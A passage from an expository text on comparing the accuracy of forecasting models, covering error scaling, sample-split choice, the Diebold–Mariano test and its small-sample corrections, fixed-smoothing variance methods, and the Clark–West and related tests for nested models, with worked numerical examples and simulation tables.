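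Scaling determines how much each error counts when outcomes differ in size. Suppose one technology costs 1,000 and another costs 10. Model A misses by 100 and 1, and model B by 50 and 5. B has the lower average error in money, 27.5 against 50.5, but A has the lower average percentage error, 10% against 27.5%. Both rankings are valid, but the first depends almost entirely on the expensive technology. Similarly, in a single series that falls from 148 to 30, unscaled errors give most of the weight to the early years. Dividing every error in one series by the same constant, however, cannot change how the models rank on that series.

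According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, nobody has found a way of scaling forecast errors that works for every kind of series. Percentage errors become very large when outcomes are close to zero, as do errors divided by those of a benchmark forecast when the benchmark is nearly perfect. The review also cites evidence that many error measures agree on the best methods when the sample is large. With only six forecasts, the measures may disagree, so it is best to choose one that suits the decision the forecast will inform.

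The ranking can also depend on the date at which fitting stops and scoring starts. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, show that trying several split dates and keeping the most favourable can more than triple the rate at which conventional tests find a difference. False findings are most likely when the evaluation sample is short. In data on stock returns and inflation, they found that the outcome of a comparison could depend critically on the split. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, similarly treat repeated attempts with different rolling-window lengths as a form of data snooping.

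### Starting at the earliest possible date

Fixing the split in advance removes the temptation to choose a convenient one, but it still wastes data. Many researchers fit models on the first two thirds of a record and score forecasts of the last third, so fifteen observations yield only five forecasts. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, tested an alternative. They start forecasting as soon as there is enough data to fit the largest model, and give the early, less reliable forecasts less weight. The score is a weighted average of the squared errors, with weights that add up to one.

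Their simulation used six models. One was a random walk with drift, which predicts the last value plus a constant, and another was an autoregression on the last four values. Three used outside variables whose future values the forecaster knew, and the sixth was a constant that jumped halfway through the record. Each model generated 10,000 series. The researchers fitted all six models to every series, made one-step forecasts from expanding windows, and counted how often the model that generated the series had the lowest error. The next table gives the averages over the six generating models. Its last column uses weights proportional to one plus the logarithm of the number of observations fitted.

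| Length of series | Last third only | Early start, equal weights | Early start, log weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38% | 70% | 71% |
| 25 | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| 50 | 82% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the early start. The weights add about one percentage point, as expected when the last forecast in a series of 15 counts only 1.4 times as much as the first. Brooks and colleagues also tried weights derived from the theoretical variance of each forecast and from each model's estimated noise. At the smallest sample sizes, these did no better than the simple weights, probably because they depended on noisy estimates.

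There is an important exception to the averages. When the autoregression with its five coefficients generated series of 25 observations, scoring the last third identified it 96% of the time and the equally weighted early start only 81%. Most of the wrong choices were the random walk. An early start judges a flexible model partly on forecasts from five or six observations, when its estimation variance is highest, although the forecast that matters will use all 25. This favours simple models, which helps when the true model is simple. With 15 observations from the random walk, the early start identified it 94% of the time and scoring the last third 52%, mostly because the latter selected the autoregression instead.

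The study also counts a success whenever the true model wins. The break-even rule implies that with 15 observations the true model may not forecast best, so a higher success percentage does not necessarily mean more accurate forecasts. The choice of scheme hardly matters when the candidates differ greatly. When Brooks and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of exchange-rate models on data from 1973 to 1982, the random walk had the lowest squared error for all three currency pairs under every weighting and split.

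For someone with twelve annual values, the early start is still a sensible default, since it doubles or triples the number of forecasts and leaves no split date to pick. If the flexible model loses only because of its first few forecasts and has done better since, that is a reason to doubt the ranking. (Whether such a gap exceeds chance is a separate question, which calls for a test.)

### Why the winner's error is too low

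When a forecaster picks the model with the lowest hindcast error, that error tends to understate the expected error of the next forecast. A model's measured error is its true expected error plus luck, and the lowest measured error probably reflects some good luck that will not carry over to the next forecast.

The understatement is large when P is small. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and each makes six forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the lower of their two mean squared errors is 31% below the true value. With ten equally accurate models, the lowest is 68% below it. In practice, models forecast the same outcomes, so their errors are correlated and the understatement is smaller, but it grows with each variant the forecaster tries. Corrections exist for comparisons of many models.

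The usual remedy is to choose a model using one set of forecasts and measure its accuracy on a later set. With monthly US data, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) used forecasts for 1980 to 1999 to choose the form and settings of its models, and forecasts for 2000 to 2024 to score them. It kept training the models on an expanding window throughout, but did not use the later errors to choose between them.

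With twelve annual values, this would mean choosing on three forecasts and scoring on three, and both steps would be nearly worthless. Hindcasts also introduce an error in the opposite direction, because their models are fitted to fewer observations than the final one. If the process is stable, fitting the line to twelve observations instead of six lowers its expected squared error one step ahead by about a quarter. The two errors need not cancel, and the record is too short to show which is larger.

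## How can one test whether two models differ in accuracy?

In a hindcast, one of two models nearly always has a lower average loss, even if both would be equally accurate in the long run. To judge whether luck could have produced the gap, a forecaster has to estimate how much it would vary from one period to another. The most common method is the Diebold–Mariano test, proposed in 1995. It is easy to compute, but its original form relies on a large evaluation sample. With few forecasts, its false-positive rate can be far above the nominal 5%.

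### The Diebold–Mariano test step by step

The first step is to calculate the loss differential for each outcome by subtracting the flexible model's loss from the simple model's. A positive differential means that the flexible model did better on that outcome. Any loss function will do. The subtraction also cancels losses that both models share, so a price shock that adds the same loss to both forecasts does not change the differential.

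The second step is to average the P differentials. If the models are equally accurate, the expected differential is zero, so the average, d̄, should be close to zero.

How close it should be depends on the long-run variance:

ω² = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differentials, γ₁ is the covariance between neighbouring differentials, γ₂ is the covariance between differentials two places apart, and so on. The variance of d̄ is roughly ω²/P. If the differentials are uncorrelated, ω² equals γ₀. If neighbouring differentials tend to be alike, each one partly repeats the last, and the average is less reliable than an average of P independent results. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, point out that even weak correlation can matter a good deal, because the covariances add up.

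The last step is to divide the average by its estimated standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/P)

The hat on ω̂² means that it is estimated from the data. In large samples, DM follows a standard normal distribution if the models are equally accurate, so a two-sided 5% test rejects equal accuracy when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The test assumes that the differentials have a constant mean and variance, and that their correlation fades as they get further apart in time. Expanding-window hindcasts meet these assumptions only roughly, because a flexible model usually gains accuracy relative to a simple one as n grows. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the estimate of the long-run variance is inflated when the mean differential changes over time. In large samples, the test then almost never rejects when the models are equally accurate on average, and it can miss real differences.

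### Ten differentials by hand

Suppose ten one-step forecasts give the differentials 4, 1, −2, 3, 5, −1, 2, 0, 6 and 2. Their mean, d̄, is 2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 60, and dividing by ten gives a variance of 6. The original test uses no covariances for one-step forecasts, so DM = 2/√(6/10) = 2.58. The normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.010, which looks like strong evidence for the flexible model.

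This p-value is too low, for two reasons. Deviations from a sample's own average are smaller than deviations from the true mean, so 6 is on average an underestimate. The normal distribution also treats the variance as known, although it comes from only ten numbers. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, introduced a correction for each problem. The first is to multiply DM by

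√{[P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P] / P}

The second is to use Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal. The t distribution's fatter tails allow for the error in the estimated variance. With fewer degrees of freedom, the variance estimate is less reliable and the tails are fatter.

With P = 10 and h = 1, the multiplier is √0.9, which lowers the statistic to 2.45. The p-value is 0.037 under the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. Most of the increase in the p-value comes from the change of distribution, since a statistic of 2.45 would have a p-value of 0.014 under the normal. For one-step forecasts, the corrected test is identical to the ordinary t-test of whether the differentials average zero.

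The t-test is exact only if the differentials are independent and normally distributed, and differences between squared errors are often far from normal. A sign-flip test assumes symmetry instead of normality. If the differentials are independent and symmetric around zero, each one was as likely to be negative as positive, so one can keep the ten sizes, try every combination of signs and count how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 20. One differential is zero and has no sign, so the other nine give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The sizes add up to 26, so the total reaches 20 only if the sizes of the negative differentials add up to 3 or less. This happens in 14 combinations. Another 14 give −20 or lower, so the p-value is 28/512, or 0.055.

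Diebold and Lopez describe two other exact tests. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also assumes symmetry, but it replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, from smallest to largest. The sign test counts only wins, as in the example of a line that beat a quadratic eight times out of ten. Here the flexible model wins seven times and loses twice, and nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time.

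| Test | p-value | Assumption about the differentials |
|---|---|---|
| Original, normal distribution | 0.010 | The sample is large |
| Corrected, t distribution | 0.037 | Independent and normal |
| Signed-rank | 0.051 | Independent and symmetric |
| Sign-flip | 0.055 | Independent and symmetric |
| Sign | 0.18 | Independent |

The sign test has the highest p-value because it ignores that the flexible model's two losses were small (−1 and −2) and several of its wins were large. The sign-flip test takes these sizes into account. It differs from the t-test mainly because it uses the ten observed sizes instead of a bell curve fitted to them. If the largest differential had been 16 instead of 6, the t-test's p-value would have risen to 0.09, because the outlier raises the estimated variance more than it helps the average, while the sign-flip p-value would have stayed at 0.055.

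Part of the disagreement comes from the small number of possible results. With these ten sizes, the sign-flip p-value can be 0.027 or 0.055 but nothing in between, so a sign-flip test at the 5% level has an actual size of 2.7%. With five or fewer differentials, neither the sign test nor the sign-flip test can reject at the 5% level, because the two-sided p-value is at least 0.0625 even when one model is more accurate in every comparison.

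P-values of 0.037 and 0.055 provide nearly the same amount of evidence, although only the first is below the conventional 0.05 threshold. The original test's p-value of 0.010 is unreliable because it depends on a large-sample approximation, which isn't justified with only ten forecasts.

The tests can also disagree because they have different null hypotheses. The t-test's is that the mean differential is zero, while the sign test's is that the median is zero. In the earlier example of a flat forecast and a zigzag one, with one outcome raised to 20, the zigzag forecast came closer in nine months out of ten, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.02 in its favour. But the flat forecast had the lower average squared error, and the t-test's p-value is 0.47. The t-test is the right one for someone whose losses grow with the square of the error, and the sign test for someone who only needs to be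 closer than a competitor most of the time.

### Why errors several steps ahead are correlated

In the twelve-year record with six-year calibration samples, the three-step forecast for year nine uses data up to year six, and the forecast for year ten uses data up to year seven. Neither forecast uses data from years eight and nine, so a surprise in either year affects both errors and tends to make them alike.

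Overlap between forecast periods can greatly increase the variance of the average error. If a quantity follows a random walk with independent yearly changes, and the forecast is always "no change", each three-year-ahead error is the sum of three yearly changes. Errors one year apart share two of these changes and have a correlation of 2/3, while errors two years apart share one and have a correlation of 1/3. The average of many such errors has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. For the average squared error, the factor is about 2.1 if the changes are normally distributed.

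Loss differentials can inherit this correlation, though Diebold and Lopez note that it may cancel if both models' errors share it. For an optimal forecast, errors are correlated only when they are fewer than h steps apart. The original test therefore estimates the long-run variance from h terms:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2γ̂₁ + … + 2γ̂ₕ₋₁

This sum tends to be too small, because measuring deviations from the sample's own average lowers the estimated variance and every estimated covariance. The 1997 multiplier corrects for this. If the differentials are uncorrelated, ω̂² is on average [P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P]/P times the true long-run variance, and this factor is the quantity under the square root in the multiplier. For ten three-step forecasts it is 0.56, so the original test would on average use little more than half the correct variance.

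The sign, signed-rank and sign-flip tests all require independent differentials, so they need changes too. Diebold and Lopez suggest splitting h-step forecasts into h groups, each containing every h-th forecast, so that no two forecasts in a group overlap. One then tests each group at 5% divided by h (a Bonferroni correction) and rejects if any of these tests does. This leaves little power in a short record. With 30 three-step forecasts, each group has ten, and the sign test rejects only if one model is more accurate on all ten forecasts in some group. With fewer than 19 such forecasts, no group has more than six, and the test cannot reject at all. One can instead test a single group at the full 5%, which here discards two thirds of the forecasts.

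### Negative variance estimates

The estimated long-run variance can be negative, although the true one cannot. For the ten differentials, the estimated covariances are −1.6 between neighbours and −1.8 between values two places apart. If the differentials had come from three-step forecasts, the estimate would be 6 − 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.8, which has no real square root, so the test statistic could not be computed. If they had come from two-step forecasts, the estimate would be 2.8 and the corrected p-value 0.011, against 0.037 for one-step forecasts. The evidence would look stronger only because the formula included one more noisy covariance.

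Such results are common because deviations from a sample average always add up to zero, so the variance plus twice the sum of all the estimated covariances is also zero. The estimated covariances must therefore add up to a negative number, even if the true ones are zero or positive, and a sum that stops after a few terms can easily fall below zero.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated 10,000 sets of forecast errors for each combination of P and h to measure how often this happens. The next table gives the share of negative estimates when the models were equally accurate and their errors uncorrelated.

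| Horizon | P = 8 | P = 16 | P = 32 | P = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 28% | 12% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 42% | 22% | 9% | 2% |

Strong correlation in the errors makes negative estimates somewhat rarer, but the pattern is the same. In a simulation matched to a published study of euro-area inflation, which had only 21 forecasts at a horizon of 12 quarters, about a third of the estimates were negative.

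The treatment of a negative variance estimate has a large effect on how often the test rejects when the models are equally accurate. The original proposal treats a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and always leads to rejection. Under this rule, with 16 six-step forecasts and strongly correlated errors, a nominal 10% test rejected 28% of the time when the models were equally accurate. Never rejecting after a negative estimate reduced this to 16%. A test based on a different variance estimate, the periodogram, which cannot be negative, came closest to the nominal 10%, at 12%.

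Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected Diebold–Mariano test for one-step forecasts and the periodogram test for longer horizons. At one step, the corrected test at the 10% level rejected equal accuracy 8.5% of the time with eight forecasts and 9.1% with 16, so it is slightly cautious even in very small samples.

In these simulations the forecast errors came from a formula, but when forecasts come from fitted models, estimation error also enters the differentials. To check its effect, the researchers compared two regressions with different explanatory variables, each fitted to 40 or 80 observations, and found almost the same test sizes as before. This suggests that estimation error has little effect on test size when the models are of different kinds, but the check does not cover a simple model that is a special case of the flexible one.

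### Allowing for error in the variance estimate

For multi-step forecasts, the 1997 correction is incomplete. It uses a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, as if the variance were estimated from P independent differentials. The estimate for multi-step forecasts also includes several covariances, which make it much less reliable. Fixed-smoothing methods take this extra uncertainty into account when setting the critical value, which the statistic must exceed for the test to reject.

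Estimates in this family require a bandwidth, which is the number of covariances to use. A common version multiplies the covariances by weights that fall linearly from one to zero over M lags, which keeps the estimate from turning negative. The usual theory assumes that M/P approaches zero as the number of forecasts, P, grows, so that the variance estimate converges to the true value. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, note that M/P may be far from negligible in a moderate sample. With 40 forecasts and M = 9, for example, it is more than a fifth.

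The fixed-b method holds this ratio, b, constant in the theory. The variance estimate then stays random however large the sample becomes, and the critical value rises to reflect this. For a two-sided 5% test with straight-line weights, it is

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

At b = 0 this gives the normal distribution's 1.96, and with M = 9 and P = 40 it gives 2.64.

Three other versions use the ordinary t distribution with few degrees of freedom:

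- The cosine version measures how strongly the differentials follow each of B slow waves. Correlated differentials drift slowly up and down, so the strength of the slow waves shows how much their average would vary between samples. Each wave contributes one degree of freedom.
- The periodogram version does the same with m slow cycles. Each cycle has a sine and a cosine part, so there are 2m degrees of freedom.
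- The block version divides the record into q consecutive blocks, averages the differentials in each and applies a t-test to the q averages, with q − 1 degrees of freedom. It treats the block averages as independent, which is plausible if the blocks are much longer than the correlation lasts.

In all of these tests, more smoothing (a larger M, or fewer waves, cycles or blocks) generally brings the size closer to 5% but makes real differences harder to detect.

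### What changes with 40 forecasts

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, applied the fixed-b and periodogram versions of the test to small-sample forecast comparisons. They proved that both remain valid when the forecasts come from models refitted on a calibration sample of limited size. They also simulated 40 one-step forecasts from each of two equally accurate models, with increasingly correlated errors. The original test rejected far too often as the correlation grew, and even with 120 forecasts it rejected 13% of the time when the correlation was strong. The rejection rates of the fixed-b and periodogram tests stayed near 5% throughout, as did that of a bootstrap, which finds critical values by resampling stretches of the observed differentials.

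They also re-examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of US economists, using a forecast of no change as the benchmark. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), which presents software for these tests, compares more versions of them on the same data. The next table shows its results for the survey's estimates of output growth in the current quarter, from 2007 to 2016. A positive statistic favours the survey.

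| Version | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Corrected, t with 39 degrees of freedom | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Straight-line weights, normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine, t with 4 | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Periodogram, t with 6 | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Five blocks, t with 4 | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

All three standard tests reject, but none of the four fixed-smoothing tests does. The third and fourth rows have almost the same statistic and differ mainly in the critical value. Shin and Schor conclude that the standard tests may be rejecting because of their inflated size, and recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the two groups disagree. When they varied the bandwidth M of the fixed-b test, it rejected only for M of 1, 2 or 3.

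The survey probably was more accurate than a forecast of no change in the last decade, but 40 quarters were too few to establish this at the 5% level. The periodogram test rejects equal accuracy at the 10% level for that decade, and both of Coroneo and Iacone's fixed-smoothing tests reject it clearly over the full 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, with statistics of 4.47 and 5.21. Coroneo and Iacone call the survey's predictive ability "partially spurious", but it would be safer to say that part of the evidence for it was spurious.

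For the unemployment estimates for the same decade, the standard test overstates the evidence that the models differ in accuracy. Because these are estimates for the current quarter, the original test assumes uncorrelated differentials and gives a statistic of 2.83. But neighbouring differentials had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because the errors of the no-change forecast persisted from quarter to quarter. Allowing for this correlation lowers the statistic to 1.81, the value one would get if the 40 quarters contained only about 16 independent results. The assumption that one-step differentials are uncorrelated is unsafe when one model is a crude benchmark, so forecasters should check it before they use the corrected t-test.

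Coroneo and Iacone found a similar pattern in only 44 quarters of data from the European Central Bank's survey. They compared the survey's forecasts of growth and inflation one, two and five years ahead with a forecast of no change. The survey was significantly more accurate at the 10% level in three of the six comparisons under the original test, in one under the fixed-b test and in none under the periodogram test.

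### How often each version rejects by mistake

Real data cannot show which test is right, because nobody knows whether the models were truly equally accurate. Shin and Schor ran simulations in which the two models were equally accurate. The simple model always predicted zero, and the flexible model predicted the average of a recent window of data. Shin and Schor set the true mean just far enough from zero that ignoring it reduced accuracy as much as estimating it did. They ran each setting 5,000 times. The next table shows how often each 5% test rejected equal accuracy, averaged over four window lengths, with P = 75.

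| Version | h = 1 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, normal | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Corrected, t | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Straight-line weights, small M, normal | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| Straight-line weights, large M, normal | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Fixed-b (same large M) | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Cosine | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Five blocks | 5.5% | 4.5% |

At a horizon of 12, the original test finds a difference that doesn't exist about three times as often as it should, and the 1997 correction removes only about half of the excess false positives. Both tests work well for one-step forecasts. The two rows with a large M use the same statistic and differ only in the critical value, so a better variance estimate is not enough on its own.

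In this design, the differentials stay correlated for longer than the original test allows. But Shin and Schor also tried a design where the correlation lasts exactly as long as the test assumes, and the original test still rejected 15.5% of the time at h = 12. The main problem must therefore be noise in estimating 11 covariances from 75 numbers.

The fixed-smoothing tests can also reject too often. In the second design, with 1,000 one-step forecasts, the fixed-b test rejected 6.8% of the time and the five-block test 9.6%. The original test's excess rejections at long horizons were much larger.

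The maximum-subsampling test, a newer option, avoids estimating the long-run variance and allows any pattern of correlation between the differentials. It performed satisfactorily in simulations modelled on those used for the fixed-smoothing tests. But its critical values come from an extreme-value approximation that becomes accurate only as the sample grows, so the test may not help when there are only ten forecasts.

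### Fixed smoothing with ten forecasts

Fixed-smoothing methods were built for small samples, but 40 forecasts is still four times as many as the ten in the hand calculation. The next table applies these methods to those ten differentials, using Shin and Schor's default bandwidths and two choices of blocks.

| Version | Estimated long-run variance | Statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
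| Fixed-b, M = 5 | 1.5 | 5.20 | 3.48 |
| Cosine, 1 degree of freedom | 1.3 | 5.65 | 12.71 |
| Periodogram, 4 degrees | 6.1 | 2.55 | 2.78 |
| Two blocks, 1 degree | 0.4 | 10.00 | 12.71 |
| Five blocks, 4 degrees | 3.8 | 3.27 | 2.78 |

The variance estimates differ by a factor of 15, and two versions of the test reject equal accuracy while three do not. With two blocks, for example, the estimate depends only on the difference between the averages of the first and second halves. These are 2.2 and 1.8, so the estimate is tiny, and only the very high critical value prevents a rejection. Another published rule for the periodogram version sets m to 0.2P^(2/3), rounded down, which gives no cycles when P is 10.

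For ten one-step forecasts, the corrected t-test is the better choice, provided the differentials show no sign of serial correlation. In the example, neighbouring differentials have a correlation of −0.27, which chance could easily produce in ten independent numbers. A sign-flip test is a useful check on whether the result depends on assuming normality.

The choice is harder with ten forecasts made several steps ahead. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues with eight six-step forecasts and strongly correlated errors, a periodogram test with two cycles rejected the null hypothesis 24% of the time at a nominal 10% level. A single cycle brought the rejection rate down to 10%, but it leaves only two degrees of freedom, so a 5% test needs a statistic above 4.30.

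## What changes when the simple model is a special case of the flexible one?

Two models are nested when fixing some parameters of the larger one produces the smaller one. For example, a straight line is a quadratic whose squared term has a coefficient of zero. Many common comparisons are between nested models, such as a constant against a trend, or a model that forecasts a series from its own past against the same model plus an outside variable. The Diebold–Mariano test can give misleading results in these cases, and the remedy depends on what "equally accurate" means.

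### Why the ordinary test misleads

Let F₁ be the simple model's forecast, F₂ the flexible model's forecast, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. With squared-error loss, the loss differential is

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(F₁ − F₂) − (F₁ − F₂)²

If the true path is straight, the line and the quadratic give different forecasts only because of noise in the estimated bend. This noise is uncorrelated with the line's error, so the first term averages zero. The second term is never positive, so the quadratic has the higher expected squared error. With six yearly observations and a forecast one step ahead, the differential averages −2.33s², and its magnitude equals the variance added by estimating the bend.

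The forecasts get closer as the calibration sample grows. One step ahead, they typically differ by 1.5 times the noise's standard deviation when n is 6, 0.3 times when n is 60 and 0.09 times when n is 600. In the limit they are identical, so every differential is zero. As *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) explains, the variance of the differentials also goes to zero, which invalidates the usual statistic. Its numerator and denominator both approach zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. If the evaluation sample grows in proportion to the calibration sample, the ratio stays centred below zero.

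Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, ran the ordinary test in 48 sets of simulations modelled on stock returns and GDP growth. The extra parameters were truly zero, so a one-sided 10% test should have favoured the flexible model in 10% of samples, but the median rate was 0.8%. The ordinary test also missed real effects. In one setting where the extra variable was useful, with 120 calibration observations and 360 forecasts, it detected the effect only 3.1% of the time. Adding forecasts without enlarging the calibration sample lowers the false-positive rate further, because the test then measures the loss of accuracy from estimation more precisely.

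### Two null hypotheses

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the null hypothesis. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two approaches. One, based on a 1996 paper by Kenneth West, compares the models at the parameter values they would reach with unlimited data. For nested models, this population null hypothesis is that the extra parameters have no predictive content. Clark and McCracken developed tests of this hypothesis in 2001.

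Giacomini and White (2006) take the other approach in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* and keep the estimation error in the comparison. Under their finite-sample null, the two fitted models have the same expected loss at the calibration size actually used. In their 2003 working paper of the same title, they argue that West's framework is not necessarily useful for choosing the method that will forecast better.

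In the six-point example, the population null holds when the true bend is zero. The finite-sample null holds at the break-even point, where the true bend equals one standard error (c is about 0.020 or −0.020). If the true c is 0.010, both null hypotheses are false, because the bend is not zero but is small enough that the line still forecasts better.

A forecaster can test the finite-sample null by using the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic with a rolling window. The rolling window keeps n fixed, so the forecasts never converge and the variance does not vanish. Shin and Schor's simulations used this setup. An expanding window does not fit Giacomini and White's theory, because the break-even bend shrinks as n grows.

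Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter, conditional null, under which nothing known at the forecast origin predicts which model will have the lower loss. This null is hard to satisfy. In the hindcast for year six of the cost example, the line's forecast was 3.56 and the quadratic's 3.66, so their expected squared errors are equal only if the true path lies exactly halfway between them, at 3.61. The true path would also have to lie halfway between the two forecasts at every other origin. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the conditional null cannot hold with rolling windows. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed a case in which it does, but concluded that such cases are unlikely and that the test usually has low power. The null about average loss is more useful for choosing between a line and a quadratic.

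### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West test the population null by removing the squared gap between the forecasts from the flexible model's squared error:

adjusted differential = e₁² − [e₂² − (F₁ − F₂)²] = 2e₁(F₁ − F₂)

This adjustment cancels the negative term in the ordinary differential. If the extra parameters are zero, the adjusted differential averages about zero. The forecaster divides this average by its standard error, as in the Diebold–Mariano test, and rejects the simple model at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645, or at the 10% level if it exceeds 1.282. The test is one-sided because useful extra parameters make the adjusted differential positive on average. For forecasts several steps ahead, the standard error must allow for serial correlation.

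In the cost example's hindcast for year five, the line's forecast was 0.15 too low and the quadratic's was another 0.125 lower, so the adjusted differential is 2 × (−0.15) × 0.125 = −0.0375. For year six, the line's forecast was 0.16 too high and the quadratic's was another 0.10 higher, which gives −0.032. Both values are negative, so the quadratic does worse even after the adjustment.

The adjusted statistic is only approximately normal, and its distribution depends on the number of extra parameters, the ratio of P to n, and the type of window. Clark and West compared the normal cut-offs with Clark and McCracken's 2001 tables. In all but four of 800 cases, the cut-off of 1.282 gave a true size between 5% and 10%. The median size in simulations was also in this range, at 8.0%. In the setting where the ordinary test detected a useful variable 3.1% of the time, the adjusted test did so 19%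 of the time.

A bootstrap had a median size of 9.6% and, in relatively small samples, did clearly better for forecasts several steps ahead. But it had an advantage because it was given the form of the process that generated the data. The smallest samples in these simulations had 80 calibration observations and 40 forecasts, so the results are weak evidence about ten forecasts from six-year windows.

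### Passing the test with a larger error

The adjusted differential is positive whenever the flexible model moves the forecast in the right direction, even if it overshoots by a lot. Suppose the simple forecast is 1 too low and the flexible forecast is 2 too high. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, so the ordinary differential is −3. The forecasts are 3 apart, so the adjustment adds 3² = 9 and the adjusted differential is 6.

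The same can happen on average. The next table gives the expected one-step-ahead differentials for the line and the quadratic, in units of s². It assumes that the true bend is constant and that the forecaster refits both models on rolling six-year windows.

| True bend, in standard errors | Ordinary differential | Adjusted differential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.75 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.67 |
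| 2 | 7.00 | 18.67 |

The adjusted differential in the Clark–West test averages zero only when there is no bend. With a bend of half a standard error, the line forecasts better, but the test will still reject the line given enough forecasts. Part of the squared gap between the two forecasts comes from the real bend, so the adjustment adds back more than noise.

Clark and West found such a conflict in US GDP growth. The simple model predicted growth from its value in the previous quarter, and the flexible one added four lags of an index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Over 80 forecasts for 1985 to 2004, each based on a rolling window of 67 quarters, the mean squared error was 3.89 for the simple model and 3.93 for the flexible one. The adjustment was about 1, and the test rejected the simple model with a statistic of 2.07. For monthly stock returns, adding the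 ratio of dividends to prices raised the error from 18.92 to 19.57, and the adjusted statistic was only 0.04.

The GDP result is evidence that the index contains information about growth, but not that the larger model, with five slopes and a constant estimated from 67 quarters, forecasts growth better. A forecaster choosing between the two models at that calibration size has no reason to switch to the larger one. Todd Clark gave related advice in the software forum thread *Clark-McCracken test*, where he wrote that if the smaller model is the true one, it should be more accurate in a finite sample and one should use it for forecasting.

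The forecaster can also average the two forecasts. The squared error of an equal average is the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. For GDP growth, this gives about 3.65, 6% below the simple model's squared error. The average adjusted differential is positive exactly when putting some weight on the flexible forecast would have reduced the squared error. The best weight depends on how well the data determine the extra parameters. In the six-point example, the quadratic should get half the weight if the true bend is one standard error, and a fifth if it is half a standard error.

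The comparison is also worth repeating as data accumulate, because a bend equal to half a standard error after six years will equal three standard errors after twelve.

### Comparing errors over different spans

Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, tests the population null by averaging the two models' squared errors over different, overlapping spans, for example all P forecasts for the simple model and the first 90% for the flexible one. Even if the forecasts become identical, the two averages still differ by chance, so the variance of their difference does not vanish. In this example, if the squared errors are uncorrelated, that variance is about 0.11/P times the variance of a single squared error. The statistic follows a normal distribution in large samples, however many extra parameters the flexible model has. A second version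 averages the comparison over many spans.

Spans of nearly equal length give the most power, and Pitarakis increases it further by applying the Clark–West adjustment to the flexible model's errors. In simulations modelled on stock returns, with the flexible model's errors averaged over the first 80% of forecasts, the adjusted test at the 10% level rejected a true null hypothesis 10.6% of the time with 500 observations and 10.5% with 1,000. The Clark–West test rejected it about 5% of the time, and the Diebold–Mariano test far less often than it should have. With 500 observations and a span of about 90%, the new test detected one moderate effect roughly 70% of the time. When the extra variable changed more slowly, and therefore varied more, the test always detected an effect of the same size.

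When the noise alternated between calm and volatile periods, ignoring this pattern raised the test's false-positive rate to about 17%. In one setting with 1,000 observations, a correction lowered the rate from 16.5% to 11.8%.

These samples are much larger than a short annual record. With ten forecasts and a span of 90%, the simple model's average includes ten errors and the flexible model's nine. If both models make the same forecasts, the two averages differ by a tenth of the gap between the last squared error and the average of the other nine. A surprise in the final year would therefore count as evidence for the flexible model, even though it affects both models equally. The ordinary loss differential cancels such shared shocks, and this advantage matters more when P is small.

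*Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) uses a related method. It splits the benchmark's squared errors into two unequal parts and takes the simple average of their means. This keeps every forecast in the calculation but gives some outcomes more weight than others.

### Should a forecaster use a hindcast to test a parameter?

Francis Diebold, who invented the Diebold–Mariano test with Roberto Mariano, objects to much of this work. They designed the test to compare forecasts whose errors are given, such as those of a survey, not to decide which model is true. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) argues that simpler and more compelling methods for comparing models use the full sample. He also rejects as largely false the belief that hindcasts are the best protection against overfitting, but he still finds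 them useful for learning how models performed during particular historical episodes.

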